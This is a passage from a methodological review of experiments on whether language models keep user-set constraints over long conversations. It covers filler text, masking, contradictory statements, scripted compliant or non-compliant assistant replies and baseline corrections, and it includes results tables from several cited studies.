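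The first experiments used essays as padding. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could still recite the evidence and question word for word in 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, yet its accuracy on those problems was 24.2% lower than without padding. Failure to find the relevant text therefore explains little of the loss.

The content of essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced the essays with whitespace. Accuracy still fell by at least 7% on every task for Llama and for Mistral-7B, another small open model, and by 48% for Llama on the sums. They also moved the whitespace in front of the evidence, which lengthened the conversation without changing the distance between evidence and question, as in the comparison between the alone and late cells of the grid. At 30,000 tokens, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

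Their last version *masked* the padding, so the model could not attend to it, but every other token kept the position number it would have had with the padding in place. With 30,000 masked tokens, accuracy fell by at least 7.9 points on every task for both models. Llama lost 50 points each on the sums and the programs. Du and colleagues conclude that input length hurts performance even when nothing in the input distracts the model.

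The masking result is puzzling for two reasons. Masked tokens add nothing to the denominator of the attention formula, so dilution cannot have lowered the scores. And if padding did harm by distracting the model, hiding it should have helped, but on the programming task masked padding lowered Llama's score by 50 points, while visible whitespace lowered it by only 19.4.

Position numbers may explain why masked prompts fail. Suppose the evidence occupies positions 1 to 200 and the question starts at position 30,201. In ordinary text, the token at position 30,201 has 30,200 readable tokens before it, the nearest of them one position away. In the masked version, the nearest readable token is 30,001 positions away. Models learn to use position from training text that almost never contains such gaps, so a masked prompt may fail because it is unlike that text. The model also reads only as many tokens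 as in the short version, so the masked prompt isn't really long. An experimenter can get the same result by deleting the padding and raising the position numbers of everything after it.

### Random words and numbers

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested whether masking is a fair substitute for adding text. Each prompt contained one statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for that code. Liu kept the prompt's length and the statement's position fixed and varied only the surrounding text. One version used neutral filler, made of random numbers, random words or a single repeated sentence. A second version masked this filler. A third surrounded the statement with others of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code.

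The table below shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The last column comes from the runs at 32,000 tokens, which used random numbers as the neutral text.

| Filler | Accuracy | Probability given to the correct code, compared with a prompt without filler |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text, visible | 0.96 to 0.99 at 32,000 tokens | 99.6% |
| The same text, masked | 0.48 to 0.54 at 32,000 tokens | 30% |
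| Competing statements | 0.11 to 0.21 at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens | 0.9% |

Masking the filler cut the model's accuracy nearly in half, while leaving the filler visible barely reduced it. So at least in this task and this model, the loss under masking does not measure the effect of added text. The loss from masking varies by model and was much smaller in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Neutral text did lower accuracy in OLMo-2-1B, to 0.91 with only 2,048 tokens.

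Du and colleagues can still reply that looking up a code is easy, while their argument concerns problems that require reasoning, and Liu's own data support them. On MMLU, Liu reproduced the loss from masking, which was 11 to 18 points with 30,000 masked tokens. Liu also ran Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU with 4,096 tokens of different fillers. It scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with visible whitespace. The visible whitespace therefore lowered the score by 23 points with no masking and no gaps in position. Liu accepts that some forms of length hurt reasoning.

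I think the whitespace caused more of that loss than the length did, because the loss was only 1.6 points with neutral text of the same length.

The question is open at 30,000 tokens. Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, and the essays Du and colleagues used, which were ordinary visible prose, hurt performance considerably.

Long runs of spaces can also make a model behave as if part of the message were missing. In one example from Du and colleagues, a model restated that x1 is 100 and that x2 equals x1. After 25,000 spaces, it concluded that it did not have the value of x2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on MMLU fell from 82.2% to 14.6% with 30,000 whitespace tokens. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model probably often failed to choose an option. GPT-4o lost one point on the same test, and Gemini 2.0 did better on school mathematics with whitespace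 than without it.

None of these experiments tests a standing constraint, since their tasks involve finding a fact or answering a question. Most of the models are also small. Liu's main experiments used models of at most 3 billion parameters, and the masking experiments of Du and colleagues used models of 7 and 8 billion. The final question in these tasks also points to the evidence the model needs, whereas a question about an earthquake doesn't remind the model of a limit on the number of sentences in its reply. Neutral text that is harmless when a model looks up a code could still make it less likely to follow a rule that the request doesn't bring up, and only an experiment that measures compliance can show whether it does.

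### Prose and trivia

Encyclopedia articles, news and trivia are a compromise between random numbers and real conversation, but Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* why one such source is not enough. They placed a school mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of filler. The filler was Wikipedia and news prose, other mathematics problems with worked solutions, or other problems without solutions.

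When the filler was neutral prose, moving the problem to the middle changed accuracy by at most 4 points at every length for three of the first five models tested. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered accuracy by 30 points at 64,000 tokens. MiMo-v2-Flash gained 2 points with neutral prose but lost 88 with worked solutions. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost nothing with worked solutions but lost 22 points with unsolved problems. Each condition had only 50 problems, so differences of around 10 points may be chance, but the largest are far too big for that. An experimenter who used only one source of filler could have reported that DeepSeek-V3.2 was either immune or vulnerable, depending on the source.

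The models' mistakes help explain these differences. Among the first five models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% at the end, so the models seem often to have solved the wrong problem. Filler can also affect the format of an answer. When Zhang, Huang and colleagues surrounded multiple-choice science questions with unanswered questions, three models lost between 28 and 46 points even with the tested question at the end, probably because they were confused about the answer format. That kind of filler is therefore unsuitable for an experiment on a formatting constraint.

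Trivia questions avoid some of these problems because each has a short answer that leaves nothing unresolved. They are also easy to check and to match in length. But they are uniform, and forty one-sentence answers in a row might keep the reply to the earthquake question short even if the model no longer followed the limit.

A small amount of irrelevant text may cause most of the drop in performance. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) put between 1 and 300 tokens of irrelevant text before a query, and the model's score for the right answer stopped falling at about 50 tokens. If compliance behaves similarly, researchers who compare only no filler with 8,000 tokens will attribute to length an effect that the first paragraph of filler produced. Adding an arm with 50 to 100 tokens of the same material helps prevent this mistake with little extra work.

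### Everyday dialogue and unrelated tasks

Filler made of real conversation brings an experiment closer to ordinary use. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test whether a model acts on something it learned much earlier. In one scenario, a user in a taxi mentions that a cello is in the trunk. Many turns later, the user gets ready to get out, and the model should bring up the cello without being asked.

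The original dialogues averaged about 2,500 tokens. The experimenters lengthened them to between 20,000 and 100,000 tokens by inserting off-topic turns before the final message. Most of these turns came from MultiWOZ, a public collection of task-oriented conversations, but scenarios about interrupted work used mathematics and coding problems instead. The experimenters excluded any passage that contained a key detail of the scenario, such as the word "cello", because it would have served as a reminder. They also excluded passages that mentioned times, which could have conflicted with scenarios about deadlines.

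Each conversation had a matching version that ended with a direct question, such as where the cello was. GPT-4o answered at least 98% of these questions correctly at every length up to 100,000 tokens. It acted on the same information over 90% of the time with no filler, but under 40% of the time at 100,000 tokens. For a version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before it answers, this rate fell from 96% to 44%.

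A model can have a piece of information available and still fail to use it. Experiments on compliance should therefore include a twin of each conversation, a copy in which the last message asks what limit the user set on the length of answers. If the model states the limit correctly in the twin but breaks it in the original, the problem lies in applying the limit. The question has to go in a separate copy because asking it before the test request would bring the limit back into the recent conversation.

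*TriggerBench* put all the extra text between the information and the moment to act, so length and distance grew together and the fall in success can't be attributed to length alone. Most of the information was also not an instruction. In scenarios like the cello one, adding an explicit request for a reminder raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 57.4% to 100% in the original dialogues and from 31.5% to 80.6% at 40,000 tokens. For rules the user had stated, such as a spending limit on takeaway orders, its success rate with explicit requests was 99.2% in the original dialogues and 98.5% at 40,000 tokens.

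That last result is the closest to a standing constraint, and it shows almost no decay. But the final messages in those scenarios tend to share words with the rule. For example, a user who mentions an $80 takeaway order is nearly restating the subject of a $50 limit. Messages don't provide such reminders for constraints on style or length, so those constraints may behave more like the cello example.

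A few added turns can matter even when they contain hardly any text. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *MT-OSC*, whose main subject is a method for condensing chat history, added one or two user turns to tasks that arrive in pieces, like those of Laban and colleagues. They used three fillers:

- They repeated a turn from the middle of the conversation.
- They inserted a turn containing only a word such as "Um" or "Hmm".
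- They had a language model write a turn that was related to the task but not needed for it. After a request to check for free meeting rooms, for example, this might be a paragraph on how quickly rooms fill up and what equipment they have.

Average performance across six models and four tasks fell by 2.5% to 3% with each of the first two fillers and by 7.88% with the related text. The related text was the most harmful on every task, while the order of the other two varied.

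| Task | Repeated turns | "Um" turns | Related but unneeded turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 85.8 | 84.8 | 82.9 |
| Function calls | 63.5 | 64.0 | 59.8 |
| Programming | 70.8 | 74.4 | 66.7 |
| Database queries | 67.7 | 63.1 | 57.1 |

An "Um" adds about one token to the user's side, so the text can hardly be diluting attention. The extra turn may instead do harm by giving the model another chance to guess too early. If so, the harm would come more from the added turns and replies than from the added tokens, and it would be limited to tasks that are given in pieces.

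The larger loss from related text is harder to interpret. The three fillers differ greatly in length as well as content, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. The related turns may also have changed the task. A paragraph suggesting virtual meetings instead could reasonably lead a model to do something other than check for rooms. The prompt used to generate these turns prohibited clarifying the instructions but not altering them. However, the scoring may understate the harm, because all four tasks counted a conversation as a success if any reply was correct, and extra turns gave the model extra attempts.

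### Text that resembles or contradicts the constraint

Liu's competing statements lowered accuracy far more than any neutral filler, but contradiction had a much larger effect than resemblance. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens where no other statement mentioned the river, accuracy stayed between 0.97 and 1.00 across the five models, even though the prompts were full of statements about other codes. When at least one other statement gave a different code for the river, accuracy fell to between 0.25 and 0.52.

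Part of that fall is unavoidable, because when a prompt gives two codes for the river in identical wording, even a careful human reader could only guess which is correct. With one rival, an even guess would give the correct code a probability of 50%, while Qwen2.5-1.5B gave it about 25% of the probability it had without filler. With five rivals, an even guess would give it 17%, and the model gave it about 4% of its probability without filler. The model did worse than an even guess in both cases.

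Contradictions also became more common as the prompts got longer. Liu drew the subject of each competing statement at random from 51 nouns, so a prompt of 512 tokens contained 0.8 rival codes on average and one of 32,768 tokens contained 50.5. A plot of accuracy against length in this condition would appear to show an effect of length but would mostly reflect the number of contradictions. Liu found that the share of attention the correct statement received explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, while length explained 2% to 8%. But in prompts without contradictions, attention explained only 2% to 10%.

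Every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction, so Liu's data cannot show whether resemblance alone does harm at those lengths. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) suggests that it can. It compared four kinds of filler in prompts of 300 records, about 20,000 tokens, padding every record to the same length and balancing the position of the evidence. Accuracy was perfect with unrelated filler but lower with records in the same format about other people or things, even though the names had little in common.

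*MUDDLE* (2026) added whole documents of matched length that were either on the same topic as the source document or chosen at random. GPT-5-mini performed about as well with random documents as with no added documents, and worse with documents on the same topic. The difference between the two kinds of document was small and varied between models.

Length and the number of misleading passages can also change together. Gao and colleagues shortened contexts from 131,000 tokens to 27,000 while keeping the proportion of misleading passages at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose as the context shrank, with similar curves for all three proportions, and they attribute the gain to length. But because the proportion was fixed, removing four-fifths of the text also removed four-fifths of the misleading passages. Isolating length would require removing only neutral passages, so that the number of misleading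 ones stays constant.

Contradiction raises a further problem in conversation because users can change their minds. If the user in the Lisbon conversation says "feel free to go into more detail" at turn 12, an eleven-sentence answer at turn 20 may be what the user wants, and scoring it as a violation would then penalize the assistant for following instructions. To introduce a competing rule without changing the user's instruction, an experimenter can put the rule in text addressed to someone else. For example, the user might ask the assistant to proofread an email that tells a colleague to write at least ten sentences. The email's wording conflicts with the user's sentence limit but gives the assistant no reason to abandon that limit.

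A 200-turn test in Ma and Liu (2025), *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, illustrates this problem and several others. Models received 12 facts or rules at the start, such as a project's codename. Every later user message contained 400 to 800 words of distracting text, some of it false. GPT-4o kept all 12 until the experimenters stopped at turn 142 for lack of time, and a DeepSeek model kept all 12 for the full 200 turns.

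This is weaker evidence against compliance decay than it looks. The assistant's task was to summarise the conversation or answer questions that depended on the facts, and GPT-4o often restated those facts word for word. A copy was therefore usually only a turn or so away, and the instruction distance stayed short however long the conversation became. Most of the test also measured recall, which *TriggerBench* found to be robust. When the user asked to change the codename, GPT-4o pointed out the original name and asked for clarification. Ma and Liu count this as keeping to the instructions, but a user might reasonably have expected the assistant to accept the new name.

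### Vetting the filler

Small flaws in filler can bias results because they accumulate with length. Suppose one filler turn in a hundred hints that longer answers are welcome. A conversation with 10 filler turns then has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such hint, and a conversation with 40 has about a 33% chance. Compliance could therefore fall as turns are added even if length itself had no effect. Reminders of the constraint would accumulate in the same way and could hide a real decline. The following procedure catches most of these flaws before the main experiment.

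1. Fix the constraints and test requests before choosing filler, because the same text can be harmless for one constraint and not for another. Trivia about European capitals suits a sentence limit but not a ban on the word "Paris".

2. Search for leaks, meaning any text that restates the constraint, hints at it or gives away part of the answer to the test request. A program can find key words, as in *TriggerBench*. A model judge is better at finding paraphrases, and Gao and colleagues used one to remove passages that gave the answer in other words. For the sentence limit, the search should cover phrases such as "in brief" and "a quick summary".

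3. Search for conflicts. Remove requests that the assistant could not answer well within the constraint, along with remarks that could cancel or loosen it. If the experiment needs conflicting text, put it in a separate arm and use the same number of conflicts at every length.

4. Run two checks on the models under test. With the constraint and the test request but no filler, they should comply nearly every time, or the request is too hard. The second check is a no-instruction baseline with the filler in place, which shows how far the filler produces the desired behaviour by itself. *TriggerBench* included a similar pair of checks, but its second one showed the model only the final message. That would miss the effect of forty short trivia answers on the length of the next reply.

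5. Match the arms in tokens, using each model's own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Liu found that a four-digit code took five tokens in some models and three in others, so equal numbers of words or characters are not enough. Match the user's messages and the assistant's replies separately, since two arms can have the same total with very different replies.

6. Use at least three sources of filler, such as everyday dialogue, trivia and unrelated tasks, and use every source at every length. If short conversations contain trivia and long ones contain coding problems, the comparison confounds length with content. Draw fresh passages for each conversation, so that one odd passage cannot affect a whole arm.

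7. Have people read a random sample of complete conversations, including the longest. Automatic filters check passages one at a time and can miss problems that appear only in combination, such as a user who claims to be vegetarian in one passage and orders steak in the next. The team behind *MUDDLE* followed its automatic filtering with human checks for this kind of reason.

It helps to report the results for each source separately as well as together. If compliance falls by similar amounts with dialogue, trivia and unrelated tasks, the content of any one source is unlikely to be the cause. If compliance falls only with coding problems, the next experiment should vary the coding problems and keep the length fixed.

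## Controlling how the assistant behaves in the added turns

Every filler turn contains an assistant reply as well as a user message. If an experimenter adds forty turns after the three-sentence limit in the Lisbon conversation, the model reads forty more replies before it answers the earthquake question, and each of them keeps the limit or breaks it. Models tend to imitate earlier replies, so each reply can influence the next regardless of what the user asked for. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that agents treat their own previous replies as worked examples, and do so more strongly when the context is longer. Adding turns without controlling the replies therefore changes both the length of the conversation and the number of examples in it.

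### Scripting the replies

Robinette and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Vanderbilt University, built a test set called VerIFY that varies the replies directly. It has 28 constraints, each with a clear yes-or-no check. Thirteen concern style, such as answering in two sentences or starting each reply with "Indeed". The other fifteen concern security and values, and most of them ban a word or a letter. Each constraint has ten test requests, and for half of these the obvious answer would break the constraint. For example, a model that must never use the word "green" is asked for the colour of grass on a sunny day. Conversations last 10, 25 or 50 turns including the test request. With ten requests for each of the 28 constraints, every arm has 280 conversations at each length.

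The filler comes from two public collections, one of trivia questions with answers and one of everyday dialogues. The experimenters left the assistant's replies unaltered, edited them all to follow the constraint, or edited them all to break it. With the question-and-answer filler, they also had the user state the constraint in every message, only in the first, or not at all. The table gives compliance rates, in percent, for Llama 3 70B, the largest of the four models tested.

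| Where the user states the constraint | Earlier replies | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message only | Compliant | 83.2 | 82.1 | 77.5 |
| First message only | Unaltered | 62.5 | 52.9 | 49.3 |
| First message only | Non-compliant | 58.9 | 31.1 | 16.1 |
| Nowhere | Compliant | 50.7 | 55.7 | 59.3 |
| Nowhere | Unaltered | 37.5 | 33.2 | 35.4 |
| Nowhere | Non-compliant | 17.1 | 12.9 | 8.6 |
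| Every user message | Compliant | 91.8 | 92.1 | 85.4 |
| Every user message | Unaltered | 74.6 | 63.9 | 60.7 |
| Every user message | Non-compliant | 75.7 | 53.2 | 31.4 |

When the user stated the constraint once, compliance fell by 43 points between 10 and 50 turns with non-compliant filler replies, 13 points with unaltered replies and 6 points with compliant replies. The three kinds of filler have almost the same number of tokens, about 4,700 to 4,900 at 50 turns, so length cannot explain why the drops differ so much. With 280 conversations per cell, the 6-point drop could be due to chance.

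The pattern is weaker in Gemma 2 27B. Its compliance fell by about 14 points whether the replies were compliant or unaltered, so bad examples cannot be the main reason for its decline.

Compliant replies can raise compliance even if the user never states the constraint. In this condition, Llama 3 70B's compliance rate rose from 50.7% at 10 turns to 59.3% at 50, presumably because longer conversations contain more examples. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B also improved, while Gemma 2 27B got worse.

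However, a model can learn a rule from replies only if the rule is visible in them. The next table breaks down Llama 3 70B's results by constraint type, at 50 turns with no constraint stated.

| Earlier replies | Style constraints | Security and values constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 57.7% | 60.7% |
| Unaltered | 3.1% | 63.3% |
| Non-compliant | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Forty-nine replies that start with "Indeed" make the rule obvious, but the same number without the word "hate" look like ordinary text, so compliant examples did nothing for the constraints that are mostly bans. Non-compliant examples show the opposite pattern, because a reply that doesn't start with "Indeed" is unremarkable, while a run of replies that all contain a forbidden word makes another one more likely. An experimenter who tests only bans could therefore conclude that compliant examples have no effect, and one who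 tests only required openings could conclude the same about non-compliant examples.

Unaltered filler is therefore not neutral, because most ordinary trivia answers break a rule about opening words but comply with a ban on the letter "q". In the arm with unaltered replies and the constraint stated once, compliance with the style constraints fell from 44.6% at 10 turns to 27.7% at 50. The growing number of replies without the required style may explain part of that fall.

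### The no-instruction baseline

When the user had never stated the constraint and the earlier replies were unaltered, 35.4% of Llama 3 70B's replies still satisfied it, almost all because they happened to avoid a forbidden word or letter. This is the no-instruction baseline for that filler. The compliance rate of 49.3% at 50 turns therefore overstates how often the model followed the instruction, because it includes replies that would have passed without one.

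The baseline also changes how large the decline looks. If $c$ is the compliance rate with the constraint stated and $b$ the rate without it, the share of otherwise failing replies that the instruction corrected is

$$r = \frac{c - b}{1 - b}$$

This assumes that stating a constraint never causes a reply to break it. With unaltered replies, $r$ was $(0.625 - 0.375)/(1 - 0.375)$, or 40%, at 10 turns and 22% at 50. Between 10 and 50 turns, raw compliance fell by about a fifth, while the effect of the instruction fell by nearly half.

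The baseline needs the same filler as the arm it is compared with. At 50 turns with compliant replies, compliance was 77.5%. Subtracting the unaltered arm's baseline of 35.4% would attribute 42 points to the instruction, but 24 of those came from the compliant examples. Against its own baseline of 59.3%, $r$ was 45% at 50 turns, down from 66% at 10. The instruction may therefore have lost influence even though raw compliance stayed nearly flat, because the examples accounted for more of it. With non-compliant replies, $r$ dropped from 50% to 8%.

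The instruction had almost no effect on Gemma 7B at any conversation length. With unaltered replies, the model's compliance was 38.6% at 10 turns, 38.9% at 25 and 34.6% at 50. When the user never stated the constraint, the rates were 35.0%, 35.7% and 36.1%. Without this second set of rates, the first could be mistaken for weak but stable compliance, when there was hardly any effect of the instruction that could decay.

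Another option is to remove constraints with a high baseline before the experiment. *SEQUOR* collected replies to 100 tasks without stating the constraint, and kept it only if each of three model judges found that at least 70% of the replies broke it. This removes rules such as answering in proper English, and it would have removed many of VerIFY's bans. The screen still allows a baseline of up to 30%, and the replies came from isolated tasks. A rule can pass and then have a much higher baseline after forty compliant filler replies, so the screen does not replace measuring the baseline with the filler in place.

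### Stating the constraint in every message

The arms that repeat the constraint hold instruction distance constant at practically zero, whatever the conversation length. Robinette and colleagues specify that a ten-turn conversation contains ten copies of the constraint, so the tenth user message, which is the test request, also carries one.

Compliance with unaltered replies still fell from 74.6% at 10 turns to 60.7% at 50. This 13.9-point loss is close to the 13.2 points lost when the user stated the constraint only once, although in that arm the distance to the constraint grew from 9 turns to 49. Growing distance is therefore not needed to explain a decline of this size. If each additional turn of distance reduced compliance, the gap between the two arms should also widen as conversations get longer, but it was 12.1 points at 10 turns, 11.1 at 25 and 11.4 at 50.

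Distance might still matter over a shorter range. Its full effect could occur within the first nine turns, which would produce a constant gap like this one. The gap could also come from the number of copies of the instruction rather than how close the last one is, as discussed in the later section on reminders.

With distance at zero, compliance depended more on whether the added replies followed the rule than on the number of turns. As conversations grew from 10 to 50 turns, compliance fell by 6 points with compliant replies and by 44 points with non-compliant ones. In the 50-turn conversations with non-compliant replies, the user had already stated the rule 49 times, each time followed by a reply that broke it. The model followed the fiftieth statement in only 31.4% of these conversations.

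### One bad reply near the end

Robinette and colleagues also tested whether a single non-compliant reply is enough to do harm. They started with compliant question-and-answer filler and inserted one non-compliant reply five turns before the test request. The model then answered four ordinary questions freely before receiving the test request.

At 50 turns, Llama 3 70B complied in 76.1% of these conversations, compared with 77.5% when every earlier reply was scripted and compliant. Compliance fell by 5 points for Gemma 7B, 10 for Llama 3 8B and 32 for Gemma 2 27B, which dropped from 63.6% to 31.8%. Gemma 2 27B's compliance with the style constraints fell from 59.2% to 1.5%. In ten-turn conversations, the same bad reply had little effect on its compliance.

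This experiment doesn't establish that a single lapse led Gemma 2 27B to imitate it in later replies, because the test arm both adds a bad reply and replaces four scripted replies with the model's own. An arm with four free replies and no inserted lapse would separate the two changes, but the experiment doesn't include one.

One attempted remedy casts doubt on the simple explanation that the model copies its earlier lapses. Whenever a reply broke the constraint, a language model rewrote it to comply and put the corrected version into the conversation. This should have removed the bad examples, yet compliance at 50 turns rose only from 31.8% to 40.0%. Repeating the constraint after each lapse raised it to 76.4%. Either the rewriting often failed, or something about the four free turns, such as the length or style of the replies, weakened the instruction even without a visible lapse to copy.

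### How far the VerIFY results extend

The four models date from 2024 and have 7 to 70 billion parameters. Current models may behave differently. The user states every constraint, so the results do not cover system prompts. The trap questions keep the absolute rates low, which makes comparisons between arms more informative than the rates themselves.

Some results suggest that editing the replies changed more than their compliance. At 10 turns, with the constraint stated once, Llama 3 70B followed the style constraints in 61.5% of conversations with replies edited to be non-compliant and 44.6% of those with unedited replies. Unedited replies already break most of these constraints, so the two rates should have been similar. An experimenter who edits replies should check that they otherwise match the originals in wording, length and quality.

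The dialogue filler gave higher compliance than the question-and-answer filler in three of the four models. Robinette and colleagues suggest that this is because the dialogue is shorter, with about 2,800 tokens at 50 turns against 4,700. Length is probably only part of the reason. For Llama 3 70B, 50 turns of unaltered dialogue gave 60.7% compliance, while 25 turns of unaltered questions and answers gave 52.9%, even though they contain only about 2,300 tokens. The dialogue replies may satisfy more of the constraints by chance. The arms in which the constraints were never stated used only questions and answers, so there is no dialogue baseline to test this.

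### An instruction against contrary examples

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, ran a starker form of the non-compliant arm on 13 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. In one version, the user's first message asks the assistant to answer every question with "USA". The next 1 to 50 assistant replies are scripted to say "EU" instead, and the model then writes its own answer to one last question. Five versions used a fixed word or phrase like this, and eight used full replies, such as translations into French when the user had asked for Russian. They ran 35 trials for each combination of model, version and number of scripted replies.

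On average, the models followed the instruction in 27% of trials with fixed phrases and 43% with full replies. These averages give extra weight to short conversations, since half of the twelve lengths have eight or fewer contrary replies. With fixed phrases, only six of the 13 models still followed the instruction more than half the time after three contrary replies. Three such exchanges contain very little text, so this early drop is very unlikely to be due to the length of the conversation or the distance from the instruction.

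The models varied enormously, and their scores on general benchmarks did not predict how they would do with fixed phrases.

| Model | Fixed phrases | Full replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |

Compliance also depended on the content of the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 followed fixed-phrase instructions 87% of the time when the phrase was true or in keeping with its training, such as "I love being helpful", and 6% of the time when the phrase was false or at odds with its training. An average over a few constraints may therefore depend more on which constraints were chosen than on the model.

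Camassa and Shiller then tested whether models resisted imitation better with full replies because they had to process each question or because the example replies varied more. In one follow-up, three models had to classify each question but answer in a single word. In another, they ignored the question and wrote one to three sentences on a set topic. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction in 17% of trials in the first follow-up and 79% or 94% in the second, depending on the topic. Gemma 3 27B showed a similar pattern, with 20% and about 40%, so varied replies seem to be harder to imitate than repeated ones. Llama 3.3 70B showed the opposite pattern, with 93% and then 51% or 73%. For most models, then, results with a fixed opening word would probably overstate how much imitation affects a sentence limit, since replies of similar length can differ in everything else.

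Models can also follow the examples because they infer that the user wants them to, which is more reasonable than copying. In one trial, Hermes-4 70B was instructed to translate into Russian but saw 43 examples of translation into French. In its written reasoning, it concluded that the user had probably meant French. A person who reads 43 French translations without objecting may want French. In another trial, the same model reasoned that it should answer "USA" and then wrote "EU", which looks much more like copying.

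Telling the model that the earlier replies were scripted should weaken its inference about the user's wishes. This raised compliance in five of six models, including from 14% to 54% in Gemma 3 12B, but lowered it from 100% to 52% in Llama 3.3 70B. The average gain of 8 points was well within what chance could produce. Having the model reason before answering helped more. With full replies, it raised compliance from 57% to 92% in GPT-5.2 and from 4% to 60% in Hermes-4.

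Past the first few turns, the design makes it hard to separate the effect of conversation length from the effects of instruction distance and the number of contrary replies. Each additional contrary reply lengthens the conversation and moves the instruction one turn further back, and no arm has the same number of neutral or compliant replies for comparison.

### Changing the share of bad replies at a fixed length

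Experimenters can remove that problem by keeping the number of turns constant and varying how many of the replies are bad. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) does this with an arithmetic task. The model has a list that assigns a number to each word, receives one word per turn, and must keep a running total. The experimenters scripted the earlier answers with a chosen rate of errors and measured whether the model updated the total correctly at turn 100.

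After 99 turns without errors, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, which suggests that length lowers accuracy. Accuracy at the same turn was lower still when more of the earlier answers were wrong, and length cannot explain that difference. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models did not refer back to their earlier answers while reasoning.

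The result for reasoning models may not carry over from arithmetic accuracy to compliance with instructions. Camassa and Shiller found that reasoning reduced the influence of contrary replies on instruction following but did not remove it. The same design still suits a standing constraint well. To test the three-sentence limit, each conversation could have 40 filler turns, with 0, 10, 20 or 40 of the replies exceeding the limit. The experimenter should place the long replies at random among the 40, because one just before the test request may matter more than one near the start.

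### Correcting or deleting past replies

Another approach starts with existing conversations and changes only the assistant's replies. *SysBench* (2024) tests whether models follow constraints in system prompts over five turns. In one experiment, it replaced the tested model's earlier replies with correct ones. Later replies then followed the system prompt more often, most clearly in conversations where each question builds on the one before. In conversations made of separate questions, the change was no larger than random variation. *SysBench* estimated that variation from turn 1, where both arms have identical input and any difference must be noise. Other experiments can use the same check without extra work.

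When a question depends on an earlier answer, a correct earlier answer also gives the model information it needs, so the stronger effect in connected conversations may not be imitation.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, removed the assistant's earlier replies. They had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer the user's messages from 350 real conversations with different versions of the history. One version replaced each earlier assistant reply with a short placeholder, and another replaced it with a one-sentence summary. GPT-5 then compared the new answers with those written from the full history.

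Summaries did about as well as full replies, and sometimes better. Placeholders modestly lowered the judged quality but left answers about equally on topic. Part of the reason is that 36.4% of the user messages after the first could stand on their own. On mathematics problems given in pieces, removing the earlier replies recovered some of the accuracy models lose in such conversations.

These measure quality, not compliance with a standing constraint. The result closest to the Lisbon example is that replacing past replies with summaries made the median new reply about 25% shorter. The models may have copied the brevity of the summaries, or they may have had less old material to repeat. Either way, long replies in the history can make it harder to keep a sentence limit at turn 20.

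Huang and colleagues also looked for cases where an earlier reply had contaminated a later one, for example by passing on an invented fact or causing the model to ignore a new request. A model judge found such problems in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies. The researchers retested the three most common types after replacing the earlier replies with unrelated text of equal length, and the problems disappeared in all 96 cases. They conclude that the content of the earlier replies caused the problems, rather than the amount of text.

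This is probably true, but the test was bound to favour it, because an invented fact cannot carry over from a reply that is no longer in the conversation. The retest also included only replies that had already gone wrong, and some of these would probably have been correct on a second attempt with the original history. Rerunning the original conversations as well would have shown how many.

Deletion also complicates experiments on length because it removes examples and tokens together, so either could be the cause if compliance improves. The 2026 study by Li and colleagues replaced replies with text of matching length for this reason, and a later section covers that control. In addition, most of the histories Huang and colleagues used came from other models, so their main results concern assistant replies in general more than a model's imitation of itself.

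### Scripted or freely generated replies

An experimenter has to decide whether to write the filler replies in advance or let the tested model produce them. Scripted replies give every model the same history, while model-written replies let lapses build up as they would in use. *SEQUOR* fixes the user messages but has the model write 50 replies, so its curves combine any effect of length with the consequences of earlier lapses.

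Those consequences can be large even if length has no effect at all. Suppose a model keeps a constraint 98% of the time as long as it has never broken it, and 60% of the time after its first lapse. The expected compliance rate at turn $t$ is

$$c_t = 0.60 + 0.38 \times 0.98^{\,t-1}$$

Compliance would be 98% at turn 1, 92% at turn 10, 83% at turn 25 and 74% at turn 50. No conversation in this example declines gradually, even though the overall curve looks like gradual forgetting. At turn 50, about 37% of the conversations have had no lapses and still comply at the original rate, while the rest have dropped to 60%.

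Splitting real data in this way gives only weak evidence of imitation, because the conversations without a lapse may have easier constraints or questions. Testing whether one lapse predicts the next in free conversations has the same problem. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) lets models generate 20-message conversations and tests whether behaviours such as refusing or inventing facts carry over from one reply to another. It places similar questions next to each other to make the conversation coherent, so a model may fail two in a row because they are equally hard, even if the first reply had no influence on the second. Only changing a reply while keeping the questions the same can show that the reply had an effect.

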